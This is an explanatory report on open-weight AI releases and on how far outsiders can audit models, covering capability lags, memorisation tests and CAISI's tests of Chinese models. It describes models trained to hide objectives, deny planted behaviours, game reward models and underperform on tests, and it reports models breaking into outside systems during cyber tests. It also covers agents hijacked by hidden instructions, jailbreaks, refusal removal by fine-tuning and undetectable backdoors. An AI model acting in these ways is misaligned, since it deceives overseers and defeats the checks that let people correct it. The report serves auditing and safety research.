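# Open release of frontier AI models, auditability, and where the commercial value of AI lies

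## What is published in an open release, and what is an AI audit?

In an open release, an AI developer puts a trained model online for anyone to download and run. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI release strong models this way. The leading American companies mostly do not. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on computers they or their partners control, and sell access to them. The choice became a political matter in Washington in July 2026. That month Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone could download and modify, matched the frontier (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

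One argument for open release rests on two premises:

1. Publishing a model lets outsiders check it.
2. Publishing a model does the developer little harm, because the developer earns its money from something else.

Anyone who accepts both will see little reason for a developer to refuse.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July 2026, urged the US government not to restrict downloadable models too early. Its signers argue that such models allow a broad community to "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time", and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter with the words "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity". The letter had 25 company signatories at first and 235 by 2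 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Google had signed by then, but Anthropic had not. The signers concede that developers lose control of weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Fewer people support the claim about money. Its best-known advocate is Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, who wrote in a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Zuckerberg argued that publishing the Llama models therefore did not undercut Meta's revenue, though it would for companies that do sell access. The signers of the 2026 letter praise open weights for creating competition among model developers and driving down costs, which is good for customers but less so for a company that depends on selling access. They do not claim that open release leaves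 developers' revenue intact.

### The parts of an AI product

A question typed into a commercial chatbot usually passes through several pieces of software besides the model. The company's program adds standing instructions that set the rules and tone for that product. A filter may check the request for forbidden subjects. The model then computes an answer, another filter may check it, and the company logs the exchange. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home has none of this other software unless they build it.

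The table sets out seven parts of such a product and what each kind of release normally discloses.

| Part | What it does | Open-weight release | Open-source release | Closed service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Sets the design of the neural network: its layers, their sizes and how they connect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights | Hold the numbers learned in training, which determine how the model responds | Yes | Yes | No |
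| Training code | Prepares the data and runs the training | Usually no | Yes | No |
| Training data | Supplies the examples from which the model learns | No | The data, or a detailed account of it | At most a summary |
| Instructions and filters | Steer the model in a given product and block some requests or answers | Optional | Optional | Mostly no |
| Usage logs | Record what people asked and what the model answered | No | No | No |
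| Internal records | Document the developer's tests, decisions and incidents | No | No | Selected reports |

The dispute centres on the weights because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, they capture what the model has learned, and others can reuse or adapt them. On their own, the weights are a very long list of numbers (2.8 trillion for Kimi K3), so a usable open-weight release must also reveal the architecture and include code to run the model.

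"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the standard definition of open-source software and has written one for AI. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) divides a model into weights, training data, and the code used to prepare the data and train the model. An open-weight release supplies only the weights. Open-source AI also includes the code and either the data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled the data. It gives users the right to use, study, modify and share the result.

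Few well-known releases meet that definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of the data that the definition requires. Full releases exist, though not of the models that alarmed officials in Washington. The American institute Ai2 publishes its Olmo models with their complete training data, and a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

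James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls the release of weights alone "open distribution". In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he grants that it lets people run a model on their own machines and keep their data private, but they still cannot see how the developer built the model or what went into it. The institute's standard is the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades releases. That tier calls for the code, the tooling, and either the training data or an auditable account of it.

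Even that standard doesn't cover the last three rows of the table. A developer could satisfy every existing definition of openness and still publish nothing about the filters on its own chatbot, the complaints in its logs or the test results its managers saw before launch. Once other people run copies of a model on their own machines, the developer has no complete log to publish, because the people running those copies keep their own logs or none at all.

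### What an audit examines, and with what access

An AI audit is an independent check of a model, system or company against stated claims or standards, ending in a finding that others can rely on. The word "audit" does not appear in the July letter, and the examination its signers have in mind is less strict. A researcher who downloads a model and finds a flaw has done something useful, but people may not have agreed beforehand on what counts as a flaw or who has to act on it.

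What an auditor needs depends on which of three things is being audited. One is the model itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits, and that they block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. These findings concern the model as released, and anyone with a copy can try to reproduce them.

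An auditor may instead examine the deployed system, which is the model together with the instructions, filters, tools and monitoring around it when people use it. This system can behave quite differently from the model alone. Mozilla notes, alongside a comparison of scores and prices, that the results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol belong to deployed systems with fallbacks, which can pass a request to another model. A ranking that places these results beside those of a downloaded model therefore compares whole systems with a model alone. A hospital or bank that downloads a model and adds its own filters also creates a deployed system, which an audit of the published weights would not cover.

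The last thing an audit can examine is the company itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as Axios reported. An auditor who wanted to know how the test environment let that happen, how soon staff noticed, and whether the company had followed its own safety rules would learn almost nothing from the weights. The auditor would need logs, messages and test records, as well as whatever employees were willing to explain.

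An auditor can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), relies largely on this level of access. AISI gave each model 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and counted how many the model solved. Because the test needs nothing from inside the model, AISI ran the same tasks on open and closed models.

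Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. For example, an auditor might submit two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the model answers "approve" to both, a black-box test finds no difference. But the probability of "approve" might be 98 per cent for the first name and 55 per cent for the second, in which case a small change in the wording could lead the model to refuse the second applicant.

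White-box access means that the auditor can see and alter the model's weights. The auditor can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to find out how much work it takes to remove its refusals. AISI reports that someone who has the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Black-box questions to the unaltered model would not reveal this.

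Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access to the model. It gives no access to the company, and it gives access to the deployed system only where the developer has also published the surrounding parts. The premise about checking is therefore strongest for the model and weak for the company and the deployed system.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models also trail the best models overall by three to seven months, depending on who is measuring and what they measure.

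*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined score designed for comparing models over time, and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had done as well. The strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 days before Raschka's calculation on 3 December. By then the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

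A lag counted like this grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this problem by averaging. It found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind between January and May 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla estimated a similar lag, about 4.4 months, from data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. For open-weight models, it doubles every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if that pace lasted.

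Researchers have studied hacking ability more closely than most abilities, because safeguards on a downloaded model are so easy to remove. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found that GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model on their cyber index, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its range reflects two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the attack simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it warns against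 applying any of these results to other abilities.

AISI's December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap was broadly unchanged. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June 2026, about five months before Kimi's weights were published.

Epoch's two figures suggest that open-weight models lag more in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, suggest the opposite. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of one from February 2026. Because the models and tests differ, a difference of two months in either direction is probably too small to support a conclusion.

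A larger doubt is whether the tests are reliable. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The gap may have changed since, but the contrast suggests that public tests make open-weight models look more capable than they are. Public questions may end up in training data, or developers may tune their models to them. If so, estimates of the gap that rely on public benchmarks are too low.

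All these comparisons also cover only models the public can use. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the strongest model in existence is longer than any of the figures here. Examining the internals of Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show a researcher how Claude Fable 5.2 works internally. The researcher can only query Claude Fable 5.2, and can't even query an unreleased model.

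## What can outsiders find out once they hold the weights?

There is a strong argument that publishing a model's weights helps outsiders check that model. Because of how language models produce text, anyone who downloads the weights can run tests that an ordinary customer of a closed service can't.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The software turns the text so far into numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with some of the weights to produce new numbers, called activations. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A customer of a closed service normally sees only the chosen tokens, while someone who runs the model on their own machine can record or change any number computed along the way.

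### What weights allow that a paid service does not

Testers who download a model's weights can always return to the exact version they tested, whereas the company behind a closed service can replace its model at any time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) counts the ability to withdraw a model as an advantage of closed models, because nobody can recall published weights. But the withdrawal also meant that researchers could no longer query the faulty version to study it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) argues that independent replication depends on lasting access to a single version, even after newer ones replace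 it. Laboratories that hold the same weights have this access without needing anyone's permission.

Exact word probabilities let a tester measure events too rare to show up reliably in repeated trials. Suppose a model, given a certain prompt, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of continuing with somebody's home address. A tester who tries the prompt 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the address. With the weights, the tester can run the prompt and the address through the model once, then multiply the probabilities of the address's tokens to get the exact chance. Some services do supply word probabilities, but companies have a reason to withhold them because, as Charnock and colleagues note, outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

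Activations give a view of what the model is computing before it writes anything. They are hard to read directly, so researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break each set of activations into a small number of "features". A person can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as chemistry or government regulation. Researchers can also change the activations, which is called steering. For example, they can record the activations for honest and dishonest answers, subtract the dishonest ones from the honest ones, and add the difference back while the model is running to try to make it more honest.

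Fine-tuning lets outsiders test for abilities that a model's refusals hide. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to do so. A tester with the weights can train it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, and then see what it can do. If it still fails after a serious attempt at this, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than a refusal would be. Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, but the company decides what training it will accept.

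Finally, anyone who downloads the weights can test the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Outside evaluators of closed models depend on the company's timetable. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and Britain's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They add that query limits on a public service can leave evaluators with too few results for a statistically sound conclusion. A developer that sees the test questions can also train the model to pass them, and one that recognises the tester can serve a better-behaved version. A developer can do neither if the questions stay on the tester's own computers. However, the public can usually begin these tests only once the model is out.

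### The argument for white-box audits

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models consisted mostly of sending them questions, and some companies thought that was enough. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check than direct access to source code.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they must guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape what they find. They will miss a hidden trigger phrase if nobody thinks to type it. Auditors who see only the final answer also can't tell whether the model declined a request or a separate filter blocked it. And a model can pass a statistical test for discrimination while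 still relying on biased reasoning, particularly if the developer knew the test and adjusted the answers to suit it.

They also classified the main methods of testing by the access each requires. The table simplifies their scheme.

| Method | How it works | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | The tester sends prompts and scores the answers | Queries |
| Probability-guided attacks | Software rewords a prompt repeatedly, keeping changes that make a forbidden answer more likely | Word probabilities |
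| Gradient-based attacks | Software calculates which changes to the prompt would raise that likelihood most | Calculations on the weights |
| Interpretability | Researchers study or alter activations | Calculations on the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Researchers train the model further and test it again | Ability to change the weights |
| Review of data and methods | Auditors read the training data, code and internal test results | The developer's records |

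An open-weight release makes every row but the last available to the public. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have the access, but they did not conclude that developers should publish their models. They proposed ways to arrange it without letting anyone copy the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a case for auditing through queries. Queries work on any system regardless of its design, and they show how that system behaves in use, which an analysis of its activations may not. The paper treats this black-box access as the minimum and examines when an audit needs more. Its position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who never said that queries were useless. In 2024 there was little direct evidence of how much an auditor gains in practice from access beyond queries.

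### Searching for a hidden objective

Some of the best evidence since then comes from experiments in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it, because the researchers already know the right answer.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the quirks of a reward model, software that scores a model's answers during training in place of human raters. The training data included invented documents claiming that reward models give higher scores for, among other things, chocolate in recipes and needless decimal places. The model learned to add these things and to conceal why. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had the weights and the training data. The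 team that failed had only the kind of access a paying customer has, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Experiments in that paper suggest that access to a model's internals helps more in detecting lies than in measuring discrimination.

This result doesn't show that auditors need weights, although people often cite it as proof. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth had neither, and either advantage might have been decisive. Someone who can search the training data for "reward model" may find the invented documents without examining any activations. Separating the two effects would have required some teams with only the weights and others with only the data. It would also have required more teams, because if access had made no difference and one of the four had failed for an unrelated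 reason, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without weights. The result is also less relevant to open-weight releases than it looks, because people who download a model seldom get the training data with it.

A later replication comes a little closer to isolating the weights. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the deceptive model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and published the rebuilt model. They trained it to resist interrogation, then ran 100 automated conversations designed to make it confess its hidden objective. It almost never did, even when the interrogating model already knew the objective. They also tried two indirect methods, one of which makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. In the original experiment, these methods exposed something about the objective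 in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples, but in the replication they revealed almost nothing.

A sparse autoencoder did better. One of its 20 most active features responded exactly where the model added a film recommendation or an unnecessary decimal. The clue was ambiguous, because in the original Llama model the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers had also searched with prompts from the model's training set, which an outsider usually wouldn't have. No teams took part, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

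*AuditBench* replaces the single model with 56 and the human teams with an AI agent, which makes it possible to compare methods properly. The models are all built on Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations, deferring to users who are wrong, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained every model to deny its behaviour. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

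With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, and none of them involves examining the model's internals. One writes the start of the model's answer, and another has the model write the user's side of the conversation. The most successful gives the model raw text to continue, without a chat format. In all three, a helper model generates many varied prompts.

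Tools that read or altered activations helped less, and only with some models. On the group that was easiest to audit, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained hardest not to confess, the agent scored three to four points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

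This result weakens the argument that weights are valuable mainly because they let outsiders look inside the model. It is less of a problem for the case for open release, because the tools that performed best require control over the exact text that enters the model, and anyone with the weights has that control. A chat service adds its own formatting to everything a customer types, and the company can refuse to let customers write the model's half of the conversation.

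The agent's limitations may also explain part of the result. In two thirds of the runs where it had the plain text-completion tool, it never used it. When a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming-competition formats in a model that cheats on programming tests, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same clues. Questioning seems not to work at all for some flaws. *AuditBench* cites a 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

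### Measuring how much of a book a model has memorised

Probabilities have given clearer results than activations. Authors suing AI companies often describe language models as copying machines, while the companies describe them as stores of statistical patterns. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of each book a model can reproduce word for word.

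Their method takes a passage of 100 tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50, and calculates the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. If p₁ is the probability of the first of those tokens, p₂ that of the second, and so on, the probability of the whole passage is

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce a 50-token passage only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, of the time. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if this probability, p, is at least 0.1 per cent, which corresponds to about 87 per cent per token. A model that had never seen the text would almost never assign such high probabilities to 50 correct tokens in a row. The researchers repeat the calculation every ten characters to the end of the book.

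*The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages this way, and each takes one pass through the model. A tester who could only sample answers would need about 1,000 attempts to expect to see a passage at the threshold once, or about 27 million queries to give every passage in this short novel the same chance. The researchers applied their method to 200 books and 14 open-weight models.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It reproduced nearly all of the Harry Potter book when given only the opening few words. The choice of words involved no randomness, so anyone with the same weights can check the result. These findings don't fit either side's description of the models very well.

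Closed models memorise books too, and outsiders have shown this without access to the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. They recovered large amounts of text from all four, although with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the near-verbatim text of *Harry Potter* stopped after the first chapter. Attempts to extract one book, *The Duchess War*, failed on every service.

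So a customer can prove that a model contains a particular text without the weights, by extracting it once. But the customer can't easily measure how much else the model contains, or show that a book is absent. When an extraction fails, the model may not have memorised the book, it may have refused, or a filter may have cut the answer off. The 2026 researchers also had to use different settings for each service, and they warn that their results don't show which of the four is most prone to reproducing books. Cooper and colleagues could rank the models they studied because they applied the same calculation to all of them.

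### The US government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has used published weights to examine companies that might never have agreed to an inspection. In September 2025 it reported how three DeepSeek models compared with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

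CAISI tested how easily agents built on the models could be hijacked by hidden instructions, such as an email telling the agent to send out its user's passwords. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Because CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, this bias must come from the model and not from a political filter on DeepSeek's website.

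CAISI found a subtler version of the same thing in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later that year. When asked about politically sensitive subjects in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. A customer could have noticed this by asking in several languages, but couldn't have been sure whether the model or the service was responsible.

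Outsiders who run the weights privately can also keep their test questions secret. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in 2026, its own figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released some two months earlier. CAISI put the lag at about eight months, using tests it had fixed in advance. On a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79, but on one that CAISI had built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 60. If CAISI had used DeepSeek's service, it would have given those private questions to the company whose claims it was checking.

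CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure. The agency downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It chose a version with the weights rounded to save memory, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its set-up wasn't causing poor results. It based its finding that the safeguards permit exploit development on ten realistic hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, although the model did refuse most openly malicious requests.

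CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact, although anyone with the weights can remove them. It therefore describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It also cautions that Z.ai's own service might behave differently, especially on safety. To compare GLM-5.2's capabilities with those of closed American models, CAISI used versions of those models with their outer safeguards switched off, which the companies do not offer to the public.

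A test done before publication also shows the value of published weights. Britain's AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

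CAISI is hardly neutral. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented its 2025 findings as proof that "American AI dominates". A reader in Beijing or Brussels has reason to want a second opinion. With the published weights, outsiders can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. They can't repeat the private ones, which are kept secret so that developers can't game them, and so critics can't check those results.

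### How many people can use this freedom

Open weights are of little use to someone without the hardware to run them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models run on a personal device and others need specialised machines. The most capable models need specialised machines. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026). At one byte per weight, the precision CAISI used, the model occupies 744 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI ran it on, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone need six of them. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need twenty at the same precision. Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, though researchers reduce the memory needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues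 did for *AuditBench*.

People can rent these machines or use open-weight models that other companies host. NVIDIA (2026) was offering GLM-5.2 on its own site by 2 July, 16 days after the weights appeared on Hugging Face. By then two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, had published their own tests, as eWeek reported in *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). Testers who use a hosted copy don't depend on the developer, but the host decides what they can see. Anyone who wants activations or unrestricted fine-tuning still has to rent the machines and run the model themselves.

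Skill is probably the tighter limit. Apart from the original auditing game, the studies of hidden behaviour described here used a Llama model less than a tenth the size of GLM-5.2, as did the most striking of the book extractions. The replication and *AuditBench* also relied on sparse autoencoders that the company Goodfire had already trained for that model and released for free. For a new model, someone has to build such tools first, and by then the developer may have released its successor. Casper and colleagues do point to independent safety studies of a larger model, DeepSeek R1, which was close to the frontier when it came out.

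Few people will ever inspect a large model closely, as the objection says, but a few competent groups are enough to check it, provided they don't depend on the developer's goodwill and they publish their methods so that others with the same weights can catch their mistakes. Having few inspectors is a more serious problem for flaws that nobody suspects, because the chance of finding those depends on how many people look and how differently they think. AI agents may help with this. *AuditBench*'s design required more than 11,000 separate investigations, far more than human teams could have carried out, but on the models that were hardest to audit, the agents found the planted behaviour only 22 per cent of the time.

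## What do published weights leave hidden?

A tester who has the weights can measure precisely what a model does, but finding out why is much harder, because training leaves no record of which text changed which weight. *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, lists questions that regulators and researchers therefore can't settle, including how strongly the training data favours white men, whether it contains instructions for biological weapons, how much of it is under copyright, and whether it includes the answers to popular benchmarks.

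Published weights also don't show what the developer knew about the model's risks. Suppose a company tests its model before release, finds that it gives useful help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and publishes it anyway. The weights would be the same if the company had never run the test. An outsider who repeats the test can establish that the risk exists, but not that the company knew about it.

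Outsiders also can't tell from a release what other versions exist. A developer may have kept back a stronger model, or one without refusal training. The Swiss project behind Apertus is unusually open about its versions. It publishes a separate copy of each model after every main stage of training, so outsiders can work out at which stage a behaviour appeared (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). They still see only the copies the project chose to publish.

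Published weights don't show how people use a model, and often the developer doesn't know either. Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of only about 70 outside deployments and somewhat more than 100 modified versions, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). The Zurich agency Liip tested the model in a search tool that answers questions about the city. The tool got Zurich's population wrong partly because its document retrieval software missed the most recent source, a fault that studying the weights would not have revealed.

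### What published training data adds

Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable releases meets the data requirement in the Open Source Initiative's AI definition. This finding is easy to misread because it appears beside the ten points of the initiative's older definition, which is for software. Those points concern licences and source code, and none mentions training data, so a developer can choose a licence that the initiative approves and still keep the data secret. Half of the ten most used models in the first edition of Mozilla's report had such a licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), which warns that this doesn't make them open-source AI.

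A few projects do publish their data. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores models from 0 to 100 on what their developers disclose and what the licences permit. Apertus, Ai2's Olmo and the K2 models from the Institute of Foundation Models tie for first at 89, losing points only for the licence terms on their data. Nvidia shares a substantial part of the data for its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scores 83. Several closed models score 6.

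With the training data, researchers could learn more about memorisation than the weights alone allow. Cooper and colleagues could calculate how readily a Llama model reproduces a passage from a book, but they couldn't look up how often the passage had appeared in training. An author suing the developer would want to know whether the passage was used at all, and a model's failure to reproduce it doesn't settle that, because the model may never have been trained on the passage or may have been trained on it many times without retaining it.

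Because Apertus's training data is published, outsiders can test whether its models have memorised it. The project trained the models with a method called the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out when calculating the model's errors. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens, so it tends to go wrong when reproducing a passage. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version, claims that this suppresses word-for-word recall even of text that appeared 128 times in training. To check, a researcher can pick passages from the published data, count the copies of each, and calculate the probability that the model would reproduce them. If the data were secret, low probabilities would not be evidence that the method works, because the passages might never have been in the training data.

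Researchers can learn more if they also have the training code and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The Open Source Initiative describes a study in which researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and tracked how the model memorised or forgot it. They could test the cause of a behaviour by experiment, whereas someone with only the finished weights has to infer it from the result. Ai2, Olmo's developer, promotes Olmo 3 as a way to trace a model's behaviour back to its sources.

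Published training data can still be hard to examine. A person reading five tokens a second without sleep would need about 95,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus models. Auditors therefore have to search the data for something specific or rely on someone's description of it. Even an open project's description can lack detail. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5*, an assessment of the public summary of that model's training data, gave the summary 54 per cent for transparency, a grade C. The summary mentions web crawlers but doesn't describe how the project used them.

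Fully open models also trail open-weight ones in ability, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025. That is one user's estimate, but his company likes the model and often prefers it for translation. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, has narrowed the gap. Liip still hadn't used Apertus in work for clients by September, because too many of the model's answers went beyond what the sources supported.

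Openness explains part of the gap. Apertus excludes material with restrictive licences and content from websites whose owners object to crawling, even if it was copied before they objected. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built on Apertus, says that giving up such data reduces performance. The exclusions also limit what auditors can learn about other companies' models by studying Apertus, since those models probably learned from much of what it left out.

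### Behaviours that somebody planted

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The planted behaviours in *AuditBench* were easier to find than a backdoor in one respect, because a tester could come across them in ordinary conversation.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether an inspector with enough access could always find a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the firm can tell a customer how to change the last few digits of the requested amount to get the loan approved.

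They give two kinds of construction. The first works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The altered model checks whether the small details of an input contain a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature. A tester who can only query the model has no practical way to find any input on which it differs from the unaltered version.

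The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. The altered numbers look random to anyone without the key, so the finished model looks like an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple training methods, random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer of random units.

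The proofs show that full access, even to the data, isn't always enough to find a backdoor, and that an auditor can't certify a model as free of backdoors just because a thorough search found none. They assume that the inspector has a realistic amount of computing time and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The first method relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the second on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a large random network. The second method also doesn't cover the large language models that companies now publish. Because of these limits, the proofs don't establish that anyone can hide a backdoor in Kimi K3 that no inspector could find.

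Verifying the training would help more than inspecting the trained model. This attack would fail if the bank supplied the random numbers and the firm proved that it had run the agreed algorithm with them. But such proofs take far more computing than the training itself, and they don't help if the firm also chooses the algorithm. Further training by the bank might not remove the backdoor either, since the signature-based kind can survive it.

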